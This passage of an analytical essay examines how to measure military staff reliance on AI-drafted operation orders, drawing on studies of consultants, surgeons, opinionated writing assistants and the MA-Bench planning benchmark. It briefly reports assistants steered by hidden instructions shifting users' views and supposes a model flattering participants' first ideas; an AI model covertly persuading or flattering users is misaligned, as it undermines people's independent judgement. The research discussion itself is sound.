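The results were 0.87 for consultants, over 75% for many product developers and 0.36 for online participants, but the formulas alone could produce large differences, so this ranking doesn't establish that professionals copy more than other people. The table applies each definition to five things a planner might submit after a model gives a response of ten sentences, each 100 characters long. It assumes that the 90% similarity threshold refers to characters.

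| What the planner submits | Retainment (consultants) | Retention (product developers) | AI's share of characters (essays) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole response | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| One sentence from it and nothing else | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| The first half of this response and the second half of another | about 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| The whole response with 12 characters replaced in each sentence | about 0.88 | 0% | about 88% |
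| The whole response plus ten sentences of the planner's own | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

A planner who copies one sentence from a ten-sentence draft gets a retainment of only 0.10, because the formula divides by the length of the longer text and counts the nine discarded sentences as edits. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call their measure conservative because it also underrates answers assembled from several responses. The sentence measure handles both cases but drops from 100% to 0% when small edits push every sentence just below the threshold. A text near the consultants' most common retainment score could therefore have a retention of zero.

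Another problem is that the consultants' average gives each answer equal weight, so a slogan counts as much as a 500-word memo. In an operation order, the same method would give the one-sentence mission statement as much weight as several pages on execution. Weighting by length would instead let a long supply annex dominate the result. Reporting the figure for each paragraph is better.

The tasks differed too. The consultants could paste in a question and get a complete answer, and they had an average of five minutes per question. They gained nothing by finishing early, because they had to stay for the full 90 minutes. The product developers had a working day and knew the business. The online participants earned $12 an hour for writing about their own lives, and the software suggested at most ten words at a time. Any of these differences could affect how much people copy, and none of the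 experiments varied them.

### Officers who have to defend the product

Boston Consulting Group hires only about 1% of applicants, and performance in the experiment could affect the consultants' bonuses and come to their supervisors' attention, but they still copied heavily. In this respect they are the most useful comparison for a military staff. An army shouldn't assume that capable officers with careers at stake will rewrite a model's draft. It should also expect that a course on prompting could lead officers to keep more of a draft, as the introduction to prompting did for the consultants, and that keeping more won't by itself show whether the course worked.

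Nobody in these experiments had to defend the text to a person who was about to act on it. The consultants' shoe company was fictional, and their graders saw only the written answers. At an approval briefing, a commanding general can ask why the crossing starts at 0400, and the planner needs a better reason than that the model suggested it. Expecting that question might make a planner check the draft more carefully. This wouldn't necessarily reduce how much of the draft the planner keeps, since a planner who confirms the time with the engineers will leave the sentence alone. The half of the consultants given a business case worked on a problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Those with access to it reached the correct answer less often than those without, even though they knew someone would grade their work.

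More people also revise a staff product. If a planner, the future operations cell and a final editor each kept 87% of the wording they received, about 66% of the draft would remain (0.87³ = 0.66). The Procter & Gamble pairs are a poor guide to what later readers do to a draft, because both members worked on the same text from the beginning.

Planners also edit drafts because new reports arrive, regardless of what they thought of the original text. The consultants' shoe market stayed the same for 90 minutes, so their edits reflected what they thought of the text or how they wanted it to read. In a headquarters, new reports could cut the share of a draft that survives from 87% to 50% overnight, even if the planner had accepted every recommendation in it. Saving a copy when the planner first passes the draft on, before the new reports arrive, would give a figure more comparable to the business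 ones.

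## Telling reliance from convenience

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, three captains on an Army brigade staff, describe drafting an operation order with an AI tool. Their brigade, part of the 101st Airborne Division, was on exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Twelve hours into planning a defence, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through the scheme for twenty minutes, and intelligence and fire support officers added details. Half an hour later, the tool had written a first draft of the order from the transcript. The brigade produced three complete orders during the exercise, in about 23 hours each.

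A comparison of that draft with the signed order might show that nearly all of it survived, though the captains don't give a figure. But the plans officer had worked out the concept at the map with the commander and the operations officer, and nobody asked the AI for courses of action. The officers could therefore have kept as much of the AI's text as the consultants who typically kept about 87% of GPT-4's, even though the officers made the plan themselves.

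AI tools may still have influenced the plan. One tool had already listed the tasks, constraints and deadlines in the division's order, and another had helped with mission analysis. If either had missed a task, the officers at the map might have planned without it. The tools also made mistakes, including wrong unit designations, invented names for control measures, and time-distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors. If they had missed an error in a travel time, the order would have included the model's judgement of that time without anyone having decided to rely on it.

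### Four explanations for high survival

Suppose an order sends the main effort along the northern route and keeps 85% of a draft that recommended the same route. This could happen for several reasons:

- Deference: the planner chose north because the draft recommended it.
- Independent agreement: the planner would have chosen north without the draft.
- Earlier steering: the planner had already told the model to go north, in a prompt or, as at Fort Polk, out loud.
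- Saved typing: the planner kept the sentences because rewriting them takes work.

More than one can apply to the same order. At Fort Polk, steering probably explains most of the decisions and saved typing most of the wording. Only deference is reliance on the model's judgement. Researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing the draft or the working conditions:

| Explanation | The draft recommends south instead | Rewriting gets easier | The planner gets more time |
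| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | The order goes south | The route stays north if the planner trusts the draft | The route may change if haste caused the deference |
| Independent agreement | The planner changes the route to north | The route stays north | The route stays north |
| Earlier steering | The planner changes the route back to north | The route stays north | The route stays north |
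| Saved typing | No prediction about the route, but the other text survives | More of the wording changes | More of the wording changes |

Changing the recommendation in a draft gives the clearest evidence of whether a planner relies on the draft or just finds it convenient. The effect of giving planners extra time is harder to interpret, because they can use the time to check the draft, polish the wording or send more prompts.

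Writers may also leave in a decision they disagree with because changing it takes effort. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered patients' questions about cataract surgery, with and without drafts from GPT-4o. One surgeon would have told the patient to wait two weeks before taking a head bath, but left in the draft's advice of one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". This was reliance, not just convenience, because the model's answer determined what the patient would read, even though it hadn't changed the surgeon's mind. If changing the draft had been easier, the surgeon might have written two weeks.

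Psychologists have a similar problem explaining why people stick with default options. *Framing the Default* lists three explanations: changing the default takes effort, people assume that a default is a recommendation, and they prefer to leave things as they are. It also cites a meta-analysis that found a fairly large average default effect of 0.68 standard deviations. A draft order is a kind of default, and the first two explanations correspond roughly to saved effort and deference.

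### Rewritten text that keeps the model's framing

A planner can also rely on a draft after discarding every sentence of it. Suppose a draft compares two sites for a river crossing and recommends one. The planner finds the reasoning weak, picks the other site and writes a new order, so the share of the draft's text that survives is close to zero. But the draft presented the problem as a choice between two sites, and the planner never considered an intact bridge 30 km downstream.

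Something similar may have happened at Fort Polk. The executive officer had an AI tool generate pointed questions about the plan, such as what happens to the fires if the main effort breaches thirty minutes early, and took them to a staff meeting. The answers could change the plan even though the wording of the questions wouldn't appear in an order.

*Reactive Writers* gives evidence of this kind of influence among people who wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant. The researchers interviewed 19 of them immediately after they finished. One participant who had reworded the suggestions said, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." Another said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. Two participants wrote against suggestions they disagreed with, which still kept them on the assistant's topics.

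Logs from 1,291 other writing sessions show the same pattern. For each suggestion on a topic, participants typed about two more words of their own on that topic. The odds that they wrote anything of their own on a topic were 1.65 times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion about it. Participants could have produced part of this correlation by steering the assistant, which continued whatever they had begun. Someone already writing about bullying would tend to see more suggestions about bullying.

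Another way to look for this influence is to ask readers what they take from a text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion as a difference in how readers perceive writers and their opinions, not as a change in the text. In a staff exercise, battalion commanders could read orders written with and without a language-model draft, then explain what problem they think the brigade is trying to solve.

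### Assigning the draft's recommendation at random

The most direct test of deference is to give planners drafts that recommend different plans. Every planner gets the same mission, map and intelligence, and a coin toss decides whether the draft recommends the northern or the southern route. The drafts should be equally long and equally well argued. Here are some invented results:

| | Northern draft | Southern draft |
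| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft survival | 85% | 85% |
| Planners who choose north | 70% | 45% |
| Planners who choose south | 30% | 55% |

The influence of the recommendation is the difference between the groups:

$$\text{influence} = P(\text{north} \mid \text{northern draft}) - P(\text{north} \mid \text{southern draft}) = 70\% - 45\% = 25 \text{ points}$$

The same amount of draft text survives in both groups because changing the route may take only a few edits. Independent agreement can't explain the 25-point difference, since the coin toss spreads planners who already favoured the north across both groups. Steering can't explain it either if everyone receives a finished draft. A wish to save typing could contribute, but only by leading planners to keep a route they would otherwise have changed.

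If nobody does the opposite of what the draft recommends, the figures also show how many planners followed it. The 45% who chose north despite a southern draft would presumably choose north with either draft, and the 30% who chose south despite a northern draft would choose south with either. The remaining 25% follow the draft. The agreement rate is much higher, averaging 62.5% across the two groups, because 60% of the matches come from planners who would have chosen the same route with either draft.

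Some planners may resist the draft, however, as the two participants in *Reactive Writers* did. If 5% of planners always did the opposite of what it recommended, 30% would have to follow it to produce the same difference. So 25% is the smallest share of followers consistent with these results.

Even with 60 planners in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 to 42 points. Researchers can get more data from each planner by independently varying several decision elements, such as the route, the start time and the size of the reserve. Two options for each of these three elements give eight versions of the draft, provided all eight make military sense.

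### Evidence from opinionated writing assistants

Experiments with assigned content already exist for short opinion pieces. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Independent judges labelled each sentence, and the researchers scored it 1 if it argued that social media is good, −1 if it argued the opposite and 0 otherwise.

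Each assisted group scored about 0.29 closer to its assistant's position than the unaided group did. The two assisted groups were therefore about 0.58 apart on a scale with a range of 2.

GPT-3's text didn't always support its assigned position. In early tests, when people argued strongly for one side, its suggestions began to support that side too, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. In the experiment, 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the assigned side. When it finished a sentence the participant had started, the figure was only 62%. A planner's prompts could similarly weaken a model's support for its assigned recommendation, which is a good reason to hand out finished drafts and test live chat in a separate experiment.

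Jakesch and colleagues also asked whether people had accepted suggestions out of "mere convenience". Only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the model, and participants wrote another 25% jointly with it. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds scored 0.38 closer to the assistant's position than the unaided group, and those who took four to six minutes scored 0.20 closer. The researchers conclude that convenience contributed to the effect but doesn't explain all of it.

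That seems right, but the comparison can't establish how much convenience contributed. Participants chose their own pace, and those who rushed may have had weaker views about social media to begin with. Assigning the time limit at random as well would fix this.

A follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026 had more than 2,500 participants and covered topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw a biased assistant's suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. This included people who accepted none of the suggested text, so the assistant influenced them even though their draft survival was zero. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* adds that warning people about the bias, before or afterwards,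 didn't help.

The size of these effects probably won't carry over to military staffs. The researchers made the assistants strongly one-sided, and the participants gave opinions, which they couldn't look up, whereas a planner can check a route against a map. The experiments still show that random assignment can detect influence that text measures miss.

### What an unaided group adds

Comparing two drafts doesn't show which of them changed people's choices. If a third group plans without a draft and 60% choose north, then the northern draft raised the share by 10 points, to 70%, and the southern draft lowered it by 15, to 45%. Each change is a quarter of the largest possible (10/40 and 15/60), so the group weight is 0.25 for both drafts. If 70% of unaided planners had chosen north, the northern draft would have had no effect on the share, and the southern draft would account for the whole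 difference between the two groups given drafts.

Comparison with an unaided group isn't enough, though, because a draft also saves time. The Fort Polk captains argue that the hours they saved let the commander and staff think harder about the fight. If planners with a northern draft choose north more often than unaided planners, they may do so because they had an extra hour to study the river. Planners with a southern draft get the same extra hour, so a difference between the two draft groups can't be due to the time saved.

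Recording first answers takes less work when the task allows it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in 33% of trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs and in 0.3% of trials where it matched, a gap too large to be explained by random second thoughts.

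### Changing the cost of rewriting

Researchers can test how much the effort of editing matters by keeping the draft the same and making it easier or harder to change. *Nudge for Good* does this with charitable giving, using two default donations that take different amounts of effort to change.

Rewording a sentence in an operation order takes seconds, but changing a decision can take hours. The Fort Polk captains point out that each refinement to a plan also changes timelines, tasks, matrices and rehearsal materials. A tired planner may therefore keep the draft's route to avoid redoing the annexes.

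Suppose half the planners have to update the annexes by hand whenever they change the route, while the other half have software that does it for them. In both groups, a coin toss again decides which route the draft recommends.

| | Northern draft: choose north | Southern draft: choose north | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes by hand | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Automatic updates | 63% | 53% | 10 points |

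In this hypothetical example, 15 of the 25 points come from the effort of changing the plan. The other 10 could come from planners who found the draft convincing or who had no view of their own. Both groups should see the same list of possible routes, because a list shown only in the software might itself prompt people to reconsider.

Researchers can also separately vary how much effort rewording takes, for example by giving some planners a tool that rewrites a paragraph in their own style. If planners with the tool keep less of the draft's wording but make the same decisions, planners without it were keeping the wording to save effort.

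Sharma and colleagues compared two ways for surgeons to change a draft, editing the text directly and telling the model what to change. The surgeons altered 34 of 144 drafts by direct editing and 51 of 144 by instruction, although edit distance did not differ significantly. They rated giving instructions as less demanding, but the answers they changed that way took 85 seconds on average, compared with 50 seconds for direct editing. An experiment on effort therefore also needs to measure the effort, since a feature that designers expect to save work may add some.

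### Defending the plan without the text

Another test is to have officers explain the plan at a blank map, without the text. An examiner might ask why they chose the northern route, what alternatives they considered, and what they would do if the bridging equipment arrived two hours late.

A planner who dictated the concept, like the one at Fort Polk, should be able to answer all of these questions, including those about points missing from the draft. One who pasted in the model's plan without much thought will probably struggle with questions about the bridging equipment. But a planner who studied the model's plan carefully can defend it well, and one with good ideas can brief them badly. The test is useful for checking whether an officer understands the plan, but it doesn't show where the plan came from.

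The test is more informative when the drafts are randomly assigned. A day after the exercise, the officers choose a route again without the draft. Suppose 60% of those who had the northern draft now choose north, compared with 50% of those who had the southern one. The draft's influence has fallen from 25 percentage points to 10. Some officers evidently put a route into the order that they wouldn't choose when starting afresh, but the brigade has already received that order.

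The experiment on social media has a similar gap. Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistants shifted what people wrote by about half a standard deviation, but shifted their answers in a later survey by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The comparison is rough because the writing and the survey answers were measured on different scales. In the survey, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group.

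The timing of the test matters too, because a defence held the next morning could miss an influence that was strong when the planner wrote the order. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, discussing a dilemma with a language model shifted people's reported value priorities by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, relative to reading a fixed AI-written text. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which used a different dilemma and no model.

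Waiting has another drawback, since officers who have signed an order for the northern route may defend it out of consistency. Giving them a new problem avoids this. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tests whether people who have worked with a biased AI system on a simulated medical diagnosis task repeat its errors when they do the same kind of task alone. A staff version would have the officers plan a second river crossing without the model. If the model's draft for the first crossing had underestimated how long bridging takes, they might make the same mistake in the second plan.

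### Prompts, reading time, source checks and edit order

Most staffs won't run randomised experiments during real planning, but their software can keep records. These records all have gaps, but they help rule out some explanations.

Prompts are the best evidence of steering, because they show whether the planner named a route before the model did. At Fort Polk, the spoken transcript served as the prompt, so any decision in the draft that isn't in the transcript must have come from the model or from another document it had. But a prompt doesn't show where the planner got the idea, which may have come from a colleague who had asked the same model.

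Reading time is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether writers are checking a suggestion or being persuaded by it. In the sessions that *Reactive Writers* analysed, suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per essay. A simulation of when they would have appeared to unaided writers gave 72 seconds, so participants spent roughly 40 seconds evaluating them. This helps explain why participants took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner. One participant typed fast to keep suggestions from appearing, which would look like fluent writing in a log.

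Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording whether people click on sources and ask follow-up questions. They say that heavy reliance with little checking may be a sign of overreliance. This method works best when all the sources are in the software. It misses checks made elsewhere, such as when a planner phones the engineers or measures the route on a paper map, and it counts opening a source as a check even if the planner doesn't read it. Officers may also click more if they know their clicks are being counted.

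A keystroke log records the order of edits. It can show that a planner wrote down the main effort before opening the draft, or corrected punctuation for twenty minutes before changing the route. But like edit distance, it can't distinguish a route the planner checked and kept from one the planner never read.

Asking the officers won't fill all these gaps. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, only about a third of the participants whose views matched their assistant's thought the assistant had affected their argument, as did about a fifth of those whose views differed. Replaying the session, as the interviewers for *Reactive Writers* did, allows narrower questions such as "What were you planning to write here?" People can probably answer that more reliably than they can say whether the model influenced them, especially within minutes of finishing.

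### When nobody rethinks what they kept

Keeping a model's text for convenience may cause harm later. For example, a planner might keep a drafted paragraph to save time, intending to check its 0400 attack time later. The future operations cell then builds a schedule around 0400, the artillery plans its fires to match, and by morning everyone treats the time as settled. The model's estimate now determines when the attack begins, even though nobody deferred to the model.

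Some evidence supports this worry. One participant in *Reactive Writers* read the suggestions in full for the first four sentences and then started accepting them without reading to the end. In the cataract study, surgeons left 110 of the 144 drafts in the direct-editing condition unchanged. Answers in that condition averaged 335 characters, compared with 90 when surgeons wrote alone, so most of them probably contained statements that the surgeon wouldn't have thought to include. One surgeon said the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

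The Fort Polk captains would reply that a draft frees people to think, and that their section chiefs caught the model's errors. This is a reasonable defence of how that brigade worked. But the captains could only report errors that somebody noticed, and they don't compare the brigade's staff with one that planned without AI.

The objection also goes too far if it covers everything in the draft. Much of an order is template text that contains no decision. The plans officer at Fort Polk had worked out the concept with the commander a few hours earlier, and didn't need to rethink it just because a language model had written it up.

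The worry is justified for decisions that nobody made before the draft and nobody checked afterwards. Staffs could identify these by going through the order one decision at a time. Suppose an order contains 30 decisions. The plans officer stated 18 of them aloud before the model wrote anything, and a named officer later checked another eight against a map, a report or a calculation. The other four came from the draft, and nobody checked them. Whatever the staff's reasons for keeping the text, it is relying on the model for those four decisions.

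Making such a list takes time, and a busy staff could easily tick off items without checking them. Requiring a short note on what each officer checked would make that harder. The first part would have taken little effort at Fort Polk, because the transcript already recorded what the officers had decided before the AI tool began to write.

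## Judging whether the reliance was appropriate

Reliance is appropriate when it improves the result, so judging it requires some measure of the result. Neither weight of advice nor draft survival includes one. For example, a staff that accepts four decisions from a model without checking them may have accepted four good ones.

The planner who estimated 6 hours for a river crossing, saw the model's estimate of 10 and revised to 7 has a weight of advice of 0.25 however long the crossing takes. If it takes 8 hours, the revision cut the planner's error from 2 hours to 1, and a larger revision would have been better still. If it takes 5 hours, the revision raised the error from 1 hour to 2, and the planner should have ignored the model. Draft survival doesn't measure the quality of the advice either. A planner who keeps 87% of a sound draft gets the same score as one who keeps 87% of a draft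 that sends the main effort into a minefield.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measure appropriate reliance and found no agreed method. Ten of the experiments use what the review calls the traditional view, which counts following wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting right advice as underreliance.

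The traditional view has the same weakness as the agreement rate. If a planner would have picked the wrong crossing site anyway and the draft also recommends it, the traditional view counts the choice as overreliance, even though the draft didn't change it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) treats this as the view's main problem.

Ten experiments use a newer approach that only counts cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. That leaves four possible outcomes:

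| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

Two rates summarise them:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}}$$

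$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{incorrect AI reliance}}$$

Someone who always ends up with the right answer scores 100% on both. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which studies advice from language models, combines them into one ratio by dividing how often people follow right advice by how often they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often, so they aren't telling one from the other.

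In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic studies. Agreement between clinicians and AI systems reached 81%, but the systems' influence on the quality of decisions varied a lot between the studies.

Most of this evidence comes from settings unlike a military staff. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, the participants were novices. The measures also assume simple answers. *How Do We Measure Over-Reliance?* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and Malizia, 2026) rewrites the existing measures as probabilities and calculates them all on one artificial dataset. This makes them easier to compare, but the paper does this mostly for choices between two options.

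### How often to follow the draft, and when

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two problems. People may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right. Showing them its past accuracy could help with this. Or they may judge that likelihood correctly but still use a poor rule for deciding when to follow the AI, for instance because they don't understand what the possible outcomes are worth.

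A third possibility is that the researcher has misunderstood what people are trying to achieve. A planner may sensibly accept a slightly worse start time to get the order out before the deadline, but a grader who looks only at the start time would mark this as an error.

The framework compares a real person with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the person's first answer, the advice and the details of the case, and knows how often each source is right in cases like it. It needs four scores:

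- $R_\varnothing$, the baseline, is the score from always using the better of the two sources.
- $R$, the benchmark, is the ideal decision-maker's score from choosing case by case.
- $R^m$ is the best score available to someone who follows the advice as often as the real person does.
- $B$ is the real person's score.

The shortfall then splits into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

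Reliance loss comes from following the advice too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In an invented example, a planner's first answers differ from the draft's on 100 decisions, and in each case exactly one of the two answers is right. Fifty of the decisions are calculations, such as fuel consumption, where the draft is right 80% of the time. The other fifty concern ground that the planner has walked, where the draft is right 30% of the time. Always following the draft gives 55 right decisions and never following it gives 45, so the baseline is 55. The ideal decision-maker follows the draft on every calculation and never on decisions about the ground, which gives 40 + 35 = 75.

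The table compares this ideal with three planners who can't tell a right recommendation from a wrong one within either group of fifty.

| | Ideal | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows draft on calculations | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Follows draft on ground | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Right decisions | 75 | 53 | 50 | 63 |
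| Relative AI reliance | 73% | 80% | 50% | 89% |
| Relative self-reliance | 78% | 20% | 50% | 31% |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0 |

Planner A gets 53 decisions right, compared with 45 for the planner's own first answers and 55 for the draft. That suggests A should have followed the draft more. But A accepted 36 wrong recommendations and rejected only 11 right ones, which suggests A should have followed it less. Guo and colleagues found this contradiction in published studies. Their framework resolves it here by comparing A with an ideal decision-maker, who follows the draft 50 times out of 100. A follows it 80 times, so A over-relies.

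Planner B follows the draft exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does but gets the worst result. In a study that reported only how often officers followed the draft, B's reliance would look ideal.

Even the ideal decision-maker rejects 27% of the right recommendations and accepts 22% of the wrong ones. Nobody could avoid these errors with the information available, but the usual definitions count them as underreliance and overreliance.

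The two losses don't show what a planner was thinking. Planner B may believe that the draft is equally reliable on fuel and on ground, or may know that it isn't but be too tired to act on that knowledge. Researchers could find out by asking planners how likely the draft is to be right on each kind of decision.

### Why plans have no answer key

All these formulas can be used only when someone knows which answer was right, and for most of a plan nobody does. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, point out that two staff briefs can differ in wording, organisation and emphasis while both are sound. The outcome in the field doesn't show which plan was better either, because a good plan can fail against an enemy who does something unlikely, and the division can't fight the same battle again with the other plan. Graders should therefore judge a decision by what the staff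 knew at the time.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) adds that designing a separate measure of success for every open-ended task is impractical. It also argues that such measures can't distinguish people who rely on a model for good reasons from those who comply blindly.

For tasks with no single correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues describe testing whether people with AI do better than people alone. This still requires a way to score quality. It also measures only the overall effect on the group, so it can't identify which planners or decisions suffered.

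Another approach is to judge reliance by how much people understand afterwards. *Offloading Score* (2026) tests users on what they remember and, for most of them, defines overreliance as reliance that leaves them with a score below 0.33. The correlation between reliance and recall was weak across all users (−0.145). It strengthened to −0.440 when the analysis left out the 30% of users who had relied heavily and still remembered a lot, but leaving out people who don't fit the trend will strengthen almost any correlation. Understanding matters for a staff because it has to change the plan once the fighting starts, but officers can understand a plan well even if the plan is bad.

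### A business case with a known answer

Researchers can also build a task that has a right answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did this for the 373 Boston Consulting Group consultants who didn't work on the shoe tasks. The consultants had to tell a chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss these details unless the user guided it.

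Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 plus an introduction to prompting, 60% did. Access was assigned at random, so it caused the drop. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 14% of consultants with GPT-4 alone, and 24% of those who also had the introduction, chose the wrong brand but would have chosen the right one without GPT-4. The true shares would be higher if GPT-4 also led some consultants to the right answer. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups is less certain (p = 0.08). Consultants with GPT-4 also finished sooner, in 26 to 31 minutes on average, compared with 38 without it.

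Other consultants and business students then graded the recommendations for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, without knowing the right answer. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average grade was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and the introduction.

The advantage held even among consultants who chose the wrong brand. Their recommendations averaged 5.3 without AI, and GPT-4 added about 1.4 to 1.8 points after statistical adjustment. That puts wrong answers written with GPT-4 at roughly 7, compared with 6.0 for right answers written without it. The comparison is rough because the people who got the case wrong may differ from those who got it right.

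The graders were told to judge the reasoning as presented, so they weren't being careless. But an instructor who reads a brigade's order after an exercise, without having worked through the problem, is in much the same position. A clearly written order used to be some evidence that the staff had thought the problem through, but it is weaker evidence when a model can write the order in a minute.

Graders of staff products should study the mission and the intelligence first, and write down which decisions matter before they read any orders. Someone can then reduce each order to a list of decisions and reasons in a standard format, so that well-written and badly written orders look alike. Clarity deserves a separate grade, because tired people may have to carry out the order at night.

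GPT-4 is old, and a current model might well solve this case. The result still applies wherever a model misses something in the documents and the staff can't tell from the draft that anything is missing.

### Choosing among one's own ideas

A staff can also rely on a model appropriately at one stage of planning and badly at the next. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, participants with AI picked the best of their five ideas less often than pairs without it (about 37% against 50%). Picking at random would find the best idea 20% of the time.

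*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that the ideas participants with AI chose were still better on average, because all their ideas were better to begin with. Suppose an unaided pair has five ideas worth 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, and a pair with AI has five that are each worth one point more. If pairs that miss their best idea pick one of the others at random, the unaided pair averages 5.75 points and the pair with AI about 6.4. If the second pair had chosen as well as the first, it would have averaged 6.75, so choosing less well lost it about a third of the one-point gain from having better ideas.

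*The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests several explanations, none of them settled. The model may have flattered participants' first ideas, where a colleague would have objected. People may also understand an idea less well when a model helped to develop it, which makes it harder to judge. There is little support for a third explanation, that the ideas developed with AI were so alike that the best was hard to spot, because the gap between each participant's best and worst idea was about the same in every group.

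If a model drafts three good courses of action, a staff may end up with a better plan than it would have written alone and still pick the second best of the three. A comparison with unaided staffs would show only the improvement, so graders also have to score all three candidates, including the two that the commander rejected, to find how much better the best one was. The staff could also rank the candidates before asking the model to evaluate them, which would at least get colleagues to voice their objections.

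The analogy is limited because the product developers chose among their own ideas, whereas a commander chooses among the staff's ideas, often after a wargame has exposed some of their weaknesses.

### Expert rubrics

MA-Bench is the most developed attempt to grade staff work without an answer key, though it covers only mission analysis. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs. Each requirement concerns one point, such as whether the brief keeps an operation to protect civilians separate from contingency plans for regime change.

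Good points earn 9, 5 or 2, depending on their importance. Certain wrong moves, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, cost 5 or 9:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{weights of good points made} - \text{weights of wrong moves made}}{\text{total weight of all good points}}$$

Suppose a brief can make three good points, worth 9, 5 and 2, and one mistake, which subtracts 9. A brief that makes the first two points and avoids the mistake scores 14/16 = 0.875. One that makes all three points and also the mistake scores (16 − 9)/16 ≈ 0.44.

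The best of twenty models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs included 58% of the good points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that required inference. About 60% of the failures were omissions, and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief referred only to "willing regional partners", even though it cited the relevant paragraph three times.

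An officer who edits a draft line by line may find nothing to correct, even if the draft omits something important. If the officer's own notes included seven governments that are missing from both the draft and the final brief, relying on the draft made the brief worse. An analyst who scores only the draft's statements will miss the omission. A rubric catches it because it lists what the brief should contain.

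A staff can't yet use the benchmark to decide whether to rely on a model, because no human planners wrote briefs for comparison. A model that gets 62% of the items right would help a staff that gets 50% alone and might worsen the work of one that gets 80%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that a planning team needs a week or more to write a brief. They also acknowledge that nobody has checked whether briefs with higher scores are better as a whole.

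Expert graders disagree with each other too. Four qualified planners graded 190 items and split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement was 0.42 on a version of kappa for several graders. Mission analysis is probably easier to grade than courses of action, since much of it consists of finding things in documents. A rubric for courses of action would have to allow credit for a good plan that the people who wrote the rubric never thought of.

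### AI graders

An AI judge, GPT-5.6, graded more than 1,000 MA-Bench briefs, each against the 74 to 170 requirements for its crisis. It matched the planners' majority verdict on 78% of the items that had one (kappa 0.54), and it agreed with individual planners about as well as they agreed with each other. Judges from two other companies ranked the models in much the same order, and none of the judges noticeably favoured its own company's models. This is reassuring, given that GPT-4 graded the consultants' shoe tasks much higher than people did. But agreement with the planners fell to a kappa of 0.21 on the most serious wrong moves. The judge also isn't given the source documents, so it can't catch an error that the rubric doesn't cover.

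A judge can rank models well and still be unreliable on single decisions. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested this with 378 player actions from nine games of an AI-refereed exercise. The players stated their odds of success, a referee turned those odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the dice rolls fixed and had AI judges rule on the same actions again.

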